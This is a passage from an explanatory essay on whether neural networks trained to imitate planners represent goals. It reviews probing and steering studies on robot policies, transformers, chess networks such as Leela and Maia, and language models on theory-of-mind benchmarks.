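
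As with the planner's badge, the information is in the activations but doesn't determine where the student goes. The probe's score is also less impressive than it sounds, because the probe read the activations at the words of the instruction, which included the object's name. The instruction did affect the policies, since all four did worse when a random sentence replaced it, but it rarely determined which object they picked up.

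Imitators may still perform better when their goals are easier to decode. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports that another group of robot models succeeded more often on instructions whose target a probe could decode more accurately. The paper notes that this association doesn't establish causality.

### What an intervention adds

Researchers can intervene by copying in activations from a different recording (patching) or by pushing them in a chosen direction (steering). If the student's behaviour changes as predicted, the later layers were using whatever the researchers changed.

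*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes three claims that people make when they say a network represents something. The weakest is that a probe works on new data like the data it was fitted on. A stronger claim is that the same probe still works, without retraining, when researchers alter the input. The strongest is that editing the activations steers the model. In the room with two objects, a probe that learned to read "left" as "A" would support the first claim but not the second, because it would fail when the objects traded places.

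Steering can change a student's behaviour without changing any representation of a goal. Near the student's output, for example, some activations encode "step left", and steering those makes it step left. The effects of changing a goal variable should depend on the layout. If a researcher switches the variable from A to B, the student should head for B wherever B is and go around any obstacles. Researchers should also check that nothing else changes. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes a demanding version of this check, which tests whether behaviour stays the same when an intervention leaves the supposed variable fixed. For a goal, that could mean patching activations between two recordings in which the planner has the same goal.

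### Beliefs about hidden states

To look for belief states in transformers, Shai and colleagues generated sequences from small processes with known hidden states, so that they could compute the correct belief at every position. One process has three hidden states and emits three symbols. The beliefs from all its possible sequences form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

They then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in a transformer's last layer to the three probabilities, and the same pattern appeared. It emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

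In this process, the probabilities of the next symbol reveal the belief, so a probe near the output could recover it from the prediction, just as an observer can recover the corridor student's belief from its output. A second process is more informative because different beliefs can go with the same prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether the first two differ. A predictor that knows its place in the cycle gives 0 and 1 equal probability before the first bit. It does the same after the first bit, whichever bit came up, but it now has to remember that bit to predict the third.

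The transformer represented these beliefs separately. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs could be read from all the layers together but not from any single layer. Shai and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, and they say they did not directly test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

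In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the joint output of two simple random machines that respond to each other, each with a hidden memory. Probes found the belief about each machine in a separate part of the activations. They then intervened, replacing the belief about one machine with the belief that a different history would have justified and leaving the other unchanged. This moved the transformer's prediction about 98 per cent of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered pair of beliefs. Partly replacing a belief gave predictions in between, which suggests that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than memorising particular cases. The intervention did not work well for some other processes.

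Although these machines have memory but no goals, the experiment resembles a test for a goal variable, because the network had to infer a hidden fact about each agent from its behaviour. When the training data left out one machine's output, the correct beliefs about the two machines could no longer be split into a separate belief about each, and the networks generally needed more dimensions to hold them. This suggests goals might be harder to find in practice, because recordings of a planner usually leave something out, such as what the planner could see.

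It is also hard to change a belief without directly changing the prediction that follows from it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem by steering beliefs in a direction that leaves the next-token prediction the same. The steering still had a distinctive effect on the models' internal representations, so the effects of changing a belief didn't come only from changing the prediction.

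### Subgoals that nobody labelled

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, studied imitators much closer to the ones in this dispute. They trained networks to predict the actions of agents pursuing goals, using recordings that contained no goals, rewards or task descriptions.

In the simpler of their two worlds, an agent moves on a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, all placed at random. It must visit colours in a fixed order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The colours are numbered 0 to 7, and the order is always built from the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, each of which counts as one subgoal. The student saw 16 tasks of three subgoals each, such as 0–1, then 4–5, then 2–3. In the harder world, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant",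 must walk to coloured areas in order by setting the torque at its eight joints. Each of the four colours is a subgoal.

The grid student was a transformer, and the ant student was a recurrent network. Both learned to predict the agent's next action and next observation.

Kobayashi and colleagues fitted linear probes to the grid student, using the true subgoals as labels. Early in a recording, the probes spread their probability over several subgoals. As the agent's moves provided more evidence, the probability concentrated on the right one. The student's training did not require it to name subgoals, so this is what we would expect from a predictor that keeps a belief about the agent's goal.

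The probe's accuracy was modest, rising from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent from the middle of the network. Guessing among four subgoals would score 25 per cent. But an observer who knew the 16 tasks would be right about 71 per cent of the time just by noting which colours the agent had visited, if every leg took equally long. Once the agent steps on the first colour of a pair, the second is certain, and only two of the four pairs ever follow any given pair. The observer wouldn't need to look at which way the agent was walking. So if the 50 per cent is an average over whole recordings, the probe recovered less than the evidence allowed. The student may have encoded more than a linear probe at one layer could read, or it may have tracked the subgoals only roughly.

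Near the output, the probes got worse when the student trained for more than 100,000 steps. Kobayashi and colleagues don't explain this. Shai and colleagues' results suggest it may happen because a well-trained network can drop distinctions from its last layer when they no longer affect the next prediction.

### Making the student pursue a chosen subgoal

To test whether the student could use its subgoals, Kobayashi and colleagues froze its weights and added a small controller at one layer. With e for the activations at that layer, the controller for subgoal g applies

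e ← e + U_g e

where U_g is a matrix of learned weights. There is one matrix for each subgoal. The researchers trained the matrices to make the frozen student predict actions well whenever the matching subgoal was active, and then switched them on in whatever order they liked.

The test task on the grid was 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3. It is twice as long as any of the 16 training tasks, and none of its transitions between pairs appears in them. With the controllers switched on in the right order, the student completed the task at a high rate, and the ant did the same on its own new sequence. Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could decode the subgoal from there through the last layer. The later layers probably turn the subgoal into individual moves, so a change near the output comes too late to affect most of that process.

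This meets the requirement that the effect of a goal variable should depend on the layout. The colours and walls were in new places in every episode, and a fixed matrix can't compute a route around walls in new positions, so the student's frozen layers must have done most of the route-finding. Controllers also worked better on students trained for longer, even though last-layer probes did worse on them, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to how well a student could be steered.

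Several things helped the controllers along:

- The researchers trained them on the true subgoal labels, which the student never had, and used the true labels again to decide when to switch.
- The recordings used for the controllers were cleaner than the student's own could be, with the agents' random errors removed. The student itself coped well with errors in its recordings.
- Predicting the next observation taught the student about the world as well as the agent. Some of this training helped, and a few students with very little of it failed to learn usable subgoals at all, though Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this failure is peculiar to their environment.

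Without the controllers, the student's chance of completing the test task was about one in a million. The student reproduced the kinds of sequences it had seen and didn't recombine subgoals by itself. It could reach any colour from anywhere, as the goal account predicts, but it chose what to do next as the mapping account predicts.

Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the need for labels. They added a second network, the metacontroller, which generates controllers and chooses when to switch between them, and trained it only to improve the frozen student's predictions. During training, it had access to the whole recording, including later events. Its switches coincided almost perfectly with the agent's changes of subgoal. When the researchers instead trained the student and metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again. The useful structure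 therefore seems to have come from the student's earlier training on prediction.

The metacontroller's controllers had a weaker effect on the ant than the switching suggests. The researchers took an internal code that had once led the ant to a particular colour and injected it at step 30 of other runs. The ant then reached that colour in 36 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent without the code. For a move between colours that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes came from noisy samples, so these figures may understate what a better-chosen code could do. A reinforcement learning system that chose among such codes still eventually learned the long test tasks, while the standard method, which explores one action at a time, failed.

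### Skill in a network trained on chess games

Karvonen trained a network on 16 million chess games that people had played online. It received each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character, without being given the board or the rules. A 16-layer version made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. A linear probe on its activations identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

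A predictor does better if it can tell how good the players are. Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate the white player's Elo rating, a standard measure of chess strength. It was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on a random network was off by only 215, partly because most players in the data had similar ratings. He then trained probes only to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe on the trained network was right 90.5 per cent of the time, and the probe on a random network was right 69.3 per cent of the time. The gap in accuracy is the fair measure of what the network learned, because training had not shaped the random network's activations.

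For the intervention, Karvonen took the difference between the network's average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. He added this "skill vector" to the activations at every character or subtracted it, and had the network play 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a draw counting as half a win.

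| Network and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The large drops are weak evidence, because many ways of disturbing a network would make it play worse. Karvonen kept the vector small enough that at least 98 per cent of moves stayed legal, but a damaged network can still play legal, bad moves. The gains after random moves are much harder to produce by accident. Karvonen attributes them to the network inferring from the random moves that the players are weak, and so predicting weak moves. His probe supports this, since it classified 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill. On this account, adding the vector restores some of the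 ability that the network was not using. If this is right, the network's estimate of the player's skill affects which move it predicts.

Karvonen also edited the network's representation of the board. He picked a piece that the network was about to move and removed it from the activations without changing the text of the game. The network's next moves were legal on the edited board 92 per cent of the time, up from about 41 per cent without the edit. But the edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, so even a successful intervention can change more than its target.

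### Skill, style and goal

A chess player's skill is like β, the measure of reliability in the formula for inverse planning, and is separate from the player's objective. The objective hardly varies in Karvonen's data because almost everyone is trying to win. A network needs no separate variable for an objective that never changes, so finding a skill variable in Karvonen's network gives little evidence about whether it also has one for winning. A better test would mix in unlabelled games of giveaway chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. To predict moves in both kinds of game, a network would have to infer each player's objective from the early moves.

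A style, such as always passing obstacles on the left, persists across situations as a goal does, but it doesn't determine where the planner ends up. Probes can't tell goals, skill levels and styles apart, since each is just a label that goes with the recording, but interventions could. Suppose a planner on the grid aims for a particular colour, tends to pass walls on the left and makes a mistake on one move in ten. Changing a skill variable in the student should change how often it makes mistakes, changing a style variable should change which side of a wall it passes, and changing a goal variable should change its destination. If someone then moves the walls, the student should find a new route to the new destination.

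Kobayashi's and Karvonen's results don't show whether goals and skill take different forms inside a network, because the two used different networks, data and methods. Karvonen adds the same vector at every character, while Kobayashi's controllers multiply the activations by a matrix, so their effect depends on what the student is currently seeing. A difference in form would make sense, because a player's skill lasts the whole game, while the way to reach a colour depends on where the agent is. But a fixed vector might also have worked on the grid. A fair comparison would need one network trained on planners that differ in both skill and goal.

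### From four subgoals to objectives in general

In the grid experiment, the researchers already knew the four subgoals. A probe can only find goals that someone has labeled, and an objective such as "arrive quickly, but avoid the wet floor unless it's urgent" doesn't fit into a short list of labels. The metacontroller partly avoids this problem because it found the subgoals without being told them, but it did so in a world built from separate subgoals pursued one at a time.

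Every colour in the test task had also been a subgoal in training. The student might therefore have a general ability to go to a coloured cell, with the colour as an input, or four separate skills and a switch between them, and either would pass the test. To distinguish the two, a researcher could include a ninth colour in the grid that agents never visit in training. The researcher could then freeze the student, train one small controller on a handful of recordings of agents going to the new colour, and see whether the student finds its way there in new layouts. If it does, its route-finding probably isn't tied to the colours it saw agents pursue in training. Xu and colleagues' robot students almost never completed a task outside the seven they had trained on, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming a general ability.

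The agents' objective was the whole sequence, since they earned a reward only for finishing it in the right order. The experiment shows that the student represented the steps, but the researchers supplied their order in the new tasks.

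## What chess networks copy from the search that trains them

A chess engine's tree search is a planner whose objective is always to win. Because the objective never varies, a student trained on the search can predict its moves without a goal variable. The student could learn to work out which moves lead to a win, or only which moves usually go with which positions. Researchers can test which it learned by using the many chess positions where only one move wins.

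Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a strong chess engine that relies on a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A tree search uses both to decide which continuations to examine.

### The search and its training target

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the search works. It starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated. At each position on the way, it follows the move with the highest

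Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far after that move, counting a certain win as 1 and a certain loss as −1. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has followed it, N is the total for all the moves, and c sets the weight of the second term. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds the result to the averages along the path and starts again.

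Suppose there are two legal moves, a quiet one with P = 0.95 and Q = 0, and a sacrifice with P = 0.05 and Q = 0.6. Suppose also that c is 2 and Q stays fixed for both moves. After six visits to the quiet move and one to the sacrifice, their scores are 0.72 and 0.73, so the search tries the sacrifice next. After 800 visits in total, the sacrifice has had about 712 and the quiet move about 88.

The engine plays the move with the most visits. Engineers train the policy network to match each move's share of the visits, here 0.89 for the sacrifice and 0.11 for the quiet move. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), the version that most researchers study learned from searches guided by an earlier network. This is distillation from a planner, in which the network learns from the search's conclusions about each position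 but has no record of the continuations that led to them.

However, Leela's network learns from more than imitation. Its value estimate is trained on game results and shares the network's 15 layers with the policy, so if some part of the network keeps track of who is winning, imitation needn't be the reason.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

The network plays well without the search. Jenner and colleagues put its rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. To find out whether a single pass through the network takes later moves into account, they collected Lichess puzzles in which one line of play is best. They discarded those a weaker network could solve and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's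 rook then gives checkmate on h4.

The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test whether those for h4 affect the decision to move the knight. Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

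They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. For each position, the head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the one weight that links these two squares to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting all the other weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

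In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square affected the first move in most kinds of puzzle, and a probe could read some information about the seventh, though not accurately. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often raised the probability of the other line, as one would expect if the network weighed the two lines against each other. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into simpler parts and also report that it considers possibilities in parallel.

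These results are hard to explain if the network simply maps positions to moves, but it hasn't copied its teacher's search either. The search examines any line the same way, adding one position at a time, usually for several hundred positions. The attention head responds mainly to one pattern, in which the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then moves to a different square. Cruz found that the head responds whether the pattern comes at the start of a line or several moves later, and more strongly if the line ends in checkmate. He says his methods can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

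Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

### Winning moves that the last layers replace

Sandmann and colleagues traced how the network's choice of move develops by applying its output stage to the activations after each layer, which gives the policy the network would have if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move first. The same selection criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, so forgetting is fairly common in positions of this kind.

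In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line includes a sacrifice. The winning move is usually a check or a capture, but the network plays a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which take only the player's move, the opponent's reply and the mating move.

One possible explanation is that the training target was wrong, and the network learned to play the quiet move by copying the search. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on each puzzle with the settings used in the network's training. They then computed the log loss of each layer's policy against the search's visit shares.

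| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the search's visits on the winning move (mean, %) | 93.1 | 95.3 |
| Probability of the winning move after the second-to-last layer (median, %) | 26.2 | 46.9 |
| Probability of the winning move in the final output (median, %) | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Loss against the search's visits, second-to-last layer (nats) | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Loss against the search's visits, final output (nats) | 2.22 | 0.52 |

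The search would have chosen the winning move in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, so if these positions had come up in training, the target would almost always have pointed to the right move.

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network also gives a higher value estimate to the position after the winning move than to the position after the move it chooses. But this comparison requires running the network again on each resulting position. The average estimated chance of winning is only 21.6 per cent in the puzzle position and rises to 75.6 per cent after the winning move. The network can therefore detect most of these wins one move later, but it doesn't reliably detect them in time to choose the move.

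The look-ahead also seems to work in forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 of these puzzles in which patching showed that the third move's square mattered and the winning move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified removed the winning move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when all of that head's other weights were cut instead. In the remaining puzzles, it is less clear that the intermediate layers found the move by looking ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, and most of the winning moves are captures, so a layer could sometimes rank the right move first without looking ahead. But Sandmann and colleagues point out that information can travel by other routes, and cutting a similar weight in a second head as well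 raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 per cent.

They suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used terms from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which score such things as king safety and threats against the player's pieces. In the late layers, the policy shifts towards moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the network's activations after the second-to-last layer in a direction that makes it give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

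That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a suppressed solution, because bold moves are usually right in puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It gained 519 puzzles in that set and lost 129. Steering at layer 2, which recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, gives better evidence that the last layer replaces a good move. The winning move's probability stayed close to its original path through most of the layers, and about three quarters of its gain came in the final layer.

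### Neither a mapping nor a faithful planner

In many forgotten puzzles, the network appears to work out part of the solution and then choose its move by a general preference for quiet moves. A network that only mapped positions to moves would have no use for information about the square where a rook will land two moves later, and one that faithfully pursued a win would play a checkmate it had worked out.

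The network's preference for quiet moves looks more like a habit that doesn't depend on what the moves are for than like the pursuit of a slightly wrong objective, such as winning without taking risks. A player who wanted only to avoid risk would still play a forced checkmate, since it ends the game and is therefore the safest move.

Training could produce this combination because of how the final layer affects the log loss. It lowers the loss by about 0.50 nats on the solved puzzles and raises it by about 0.51 on the forgotten ones. If training contained only these two kinds of position, the final layer would lower the average loss as long as solved positions were slightly more common. The real training mixture is different, and Sandmann and colleagues think the forgotten positions most likely never occurred in it. A habit that is usually right can therefore persist even in unusual positions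 where the search would reject it.

Finding a planning mechanism inside a student may not settle the dispute, because the student can act against the mechanism's result even when the mechanism affects its output. A wrong move also doesn't prove that the student lacks the mechanism. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran their interventions on only one.

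### Objective, search, shortcuts and mistakes

The visit counts that train Leela's policy reflect the objective through checkmates, which the search scores exactly, and through value estimates that come from game results. The counts also depend on the search procedure, which determines how evidence about later positions changes them, and on the earlier network's policy, which acts as a shortcut by determining which moves the search examines first. Some features of the counts are accidental, because in training games the search adds random noise to the policy and examines nearly every legal move at least once, however bad it is. The student network has to match the combined counts without any indication of which part came from which source.

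The network probably copied some side effects of the search that trained it. Sandmann and colleagues list the probability of every legal move in one puzzle. The final output gives the winning move 87.6 per cent and all but three of the other 37 moves between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, including a check that loses the queen for nothing. The network's middle layers give many of these moves less than 0.1 per cent. One visit out of 800 is about 0.12 per cent, so the similar low probabilities in the final output may well come from the visits the search has to make to every move.

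The search would have solved nearly all of the forgotten puzzles, so the student didn't copy these failures from it. The student seems to have developed its preference for safe play by fitting a great many positions at once.

Comparing a student's errors with its teacher's, position by position, can help researchers tell these possibilities apart. For example, a teacher that looks three moves ahead finds a checkmate that takes three moves and misses one that takes five. A student that copied only the objective, and that searches further than the teacher, plays both checkmates, so it plays better than the teacher but imitates it less accurately. A student that copied the search together with its limit plays the short checkmate and misses the long one. A student that learned only that quiet moves are usually right may miss both. An average score for matching the teacher's moves would hide most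 of these differences.

A network's shortcuts can also affect the next search it learns from, because its policy guides that search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the whole engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on search size, comparing the normal policy with the one read out after the second-to-last layer.

| Limit on the search (positions) | Engine plays the winning move, final policy (%) | Engine plays the winning move, policy from the second-to-last layer (%) |
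|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

A long search corrects the old student's habit almost completely. But if engineers trained a new student on searches of eight positions, that habit would still determine many of the targets, and the new student would learn it as if it were a result of the search.

### Predicting a limited player's errors

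Human chess players try to win but overlook things, so a network trained on their games instead of on search has to predict what they overlook to imitate them well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that ordinary engines do this badly. Weakening a strong engine doesn't make it play like a human of any particular level. This supports Cohen and Hutter's view that the difference between human and optimal planning is visible in the data.

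Maia is a network that learned from Lichess games to predict human moves without a tree search. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), it matches more than half of human moves, in a game that averages over 30 legal moves per turn. It also reproduces some documented human biases. For example, it favors captures and checks more than Leela does, and people notice these more easily than subtler moves. But it is no less likely than Leela to move pieces backwards, which people tend to avoid.

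A version of Maia trained for one level of skill predicts players at other levels much less accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single model that takes both players' skill as an input. For almost all combinations of skill, it predicted moves better than two older models trained for ratings of 1100 and 1900. Bad moves remained the hardest to predict for every model. The paper explains that players try to avoid mistakes, so good moves are more predictable, while bad ones can be more random.

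Maia's success shows that a student can learn some of a planner's limits, but not in what form it learns them. The student might calculate what an 1100-rated player would see, or it might have learned that players at that level usually take an undefended pawn. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Maia also has a separate network for predicting blunders. Karvonen's chess network learned a representation of skill from the moves, while Maia-2 is given the skill level as an input.

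In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) give each agent a hidden budget that determines how long an iterative planning algorithm can run before the agent has to choose. Their method infers this budget together with the agent's goals. They criticise the usual approach, which explains errors by adding the same kind of random noise to optimal decisions.

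Suppose a player's budget is one, three or five moves of look-ahead, with equal probability. The player finds a win with probability 0.9 if it lies within the budget and 0.2 if it doesn't. An observer sees the player find a one-move win and a three-move win, and then miss a five-move win. The likelihoods of these results are

- 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 for a budget of one
- 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 for a budget of three
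- 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for a budget of five

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the budget is three is 0.648 / 0.873, or about 0.74. The observer should then expect the player to find the next three-move win with probability 0.78 and the next five-move win with probability 0.26. A model with the same error rate for every win would predict that the player finds about two thirds of each kind.

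Jacob and colleagues tested the approach on people's routes, on what speakers mean by what they say, and on moves in human chess games. It predicted as well as the noise-based models or better. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill and task difficulty, so they seem to measure something real about the person. The results show that a planner's limits are useful for prediction and that a student which ignores them will make avoidable errors. But the researchers built both the budget and the planning algorithm into the model, so the results don't show that a network trained only on moves would infer a budget by itself.

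### A robot that copied its teacher's jitter

Accurately predicting a chess player's blunders is useful if the aim is to predict the player, but the same accuracy can do harm if the aim is to get a task done. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, describe a robot that has to pick up two parts and assemble them. A general robot model, which acts on camera images and a written instruction, could do the early stages but struggled with the final assembly, so they trained a small specialist network by reinforcement learning to take over for that stage. The combination succeeded every time, but the specialist's movements were jittery.

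The researchers then tried to teach the skill to the general model directly by training it on ten recordings of the specialist's work. The robot's success rate fell to 60 per cent (18 of 30 trials), and its movements became jittery. A recording of a successful assembly doesn't show which small movements corrected the position of the part and which were accidents, so the model learned both. It also reached situations that the recordings didn't cover, as often happens with models trained by imitation.

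Jiang, Xie and colleagues' remedy also uses the critic that reinforcement learning had produced, a network that estimates how much an action contributes to success. In each situation during the assembly stage, the specialist proposes several actions and the student learns from all of them, with more weight on those the critic rates higher. An action's weight is proportional to exp(score / τ), where the score is the critic's rating of it relative to the other proposals and τ controls how strongly the ratings affect the weights. Afterwards, the student acts alone, and the specialist and critic supply new targets for the situations it reaches.

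With this training, the general model succeeded without the specialist in all 30 trials on each of six tasks. The average jerk, a measure of how abruptly the robot's movement changes, was 30 to 68 per cent lower than when the specialist took over. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critic's ratings and how much from practice in new situations. In either case, the student learns only which actions to take. The critic's knowledge of what the actions are for affects which examples are chosen, but the training doesn't require the student to represent that knowledge.

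## Language models predicting what a described agent will do

The chess network and the assembly robot each learned from one teacher, but a language model, which is trained to predict the next word of a text, learns from millions of writers with different beliefs and goals. As in the two-goal corridor, such a model should predict better if it infers what the writer is trying to do. Language models are therefore a very large-scale test of the goal account.

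In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced a text, and of other agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next. If he is right, some language models have learned to represent agents' goals without being designed to.

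### An encyclopaedia with inconsistent authors

Andreas illustrates the idea with a toy encyclopaedia that has three kinds of author. Some believe the propositions in set A, some believe those in set B, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a random list of ten propositions that its author believes, and it doesn't mention who the author is. He trained a recurrent network on 10,000 articles to predict the next proposition.

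After the network had read five propositions, a linear probe on its internal state identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. This is about the best possible result, since the maximum is about 97.9 per cent if A and B are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets will draw all five propositions from the same set one time in 16, making the article indistinguishable from one by an author who believes only that set. This happens in one in 48 of all articles. Andreas then set the network's starting state to its average over articles by A-type authors, and the network wrote like an A-type author 89 per cent of the time.

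These authors differ in their beliefs but don't plan anything. The network could do all this by counting the propositions from each set, much as the corridor student counts steps.

Andreas's example for desires comes from larger models and TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully with a standard prompt. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave facts about the test questions. Andreas takes this as evidence that the model was simulating an author who wants to inform. But a model that only continues in the style of its prompt would also improve, because the professor's prompt included careful answers to other questions. Separating a goal from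 a style would take a diagnostic situation, in which the two lead to different answers.

Andreas describes the representations found in language models so far as narrow slices that are useful for specific tasks. Like Millidge, he doubts that a network of fixed depth can do the kind of search that planning often needs.

### Knowing what Mary knows

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can predict a person's next action from her state of mind. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

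The benchmark has 1,147 such stories, covering ten kinds of situation in which someone lacks a piece of information. Language models wrote them, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators found valid in every respect. Mary has the ordinary goal of buying food she can eat, which the story never states. To predict her action, a model has to combine that goal with what she knows. According to the goal account, learning to predict well should teach a model this kind of computation.

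The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50 on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 62.5 | 26.9 | 50.0 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5 | 35.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0 | 40.6 | 22.3 |

Larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-5, judged the agent's awareness correctly more than 95 per cent of the time but scored at least 30 percentage points lower on predicting its action. Only o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored above 80 per cent on the action, at 84.1.

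Scores far below 50 mean that Claude-3-Haiku usually chose the action of somebody who knows about the mould, so it was predicting from the facts in the story and not from what Mary knew. One possible reason is that a detail like mould usually affects what happens next in a story, so a model trained on stories predicts that it will.

The design also leaves room for simpler explanations. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the awareness question is always no, and the right answer to the last question is always that the action was reasonable. A model inclined to answer "no" would do very well on the awareness question and very badly on the last one without tracking anybody's knowledge. This bias affects the question about the action less, because that question offers a choice of two actions. But a model that always expected people to carry on as normal would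 get a perfect score on it. Adding matched stories in which Mary has looked inside the can would reveal both biases.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to close the gap in three small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, judged a character's awareness correctly 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the character's action correctly 28.9 per cent of the time. Adding a reminder of the character's state of mind to the prompt raised its action score to 63.2 per cent. Combining the reminder with brief training on an answered question from a related story before each test raised the score to 69.7 per cent.

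The reminder gave the model almost nothing that it couldn't already work out when asked. The model had the information but mostly didn't use it to predict the action, like the student that ignored the planner's visible badge. Saxena and colleagues caution that such recovery doesn't prove that the model already contained everything it needed.

Their results with answered examples are harder to interpret. Putting an answered example in the prompt raised Llama's score on predicting the action to 66.0 per cent but lowered its score on judging whether the action was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0. A model that had begun to reason from the character's knowledge should have improved on both. The example may have shown Llama only that characters in these stories carry on as normal.

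Neither study covers the strongest models of 2026. Gu and colleagues' list of models ends with GPT-5. The stories are public, so newer models may have trained on them.

### A model of people in experiments

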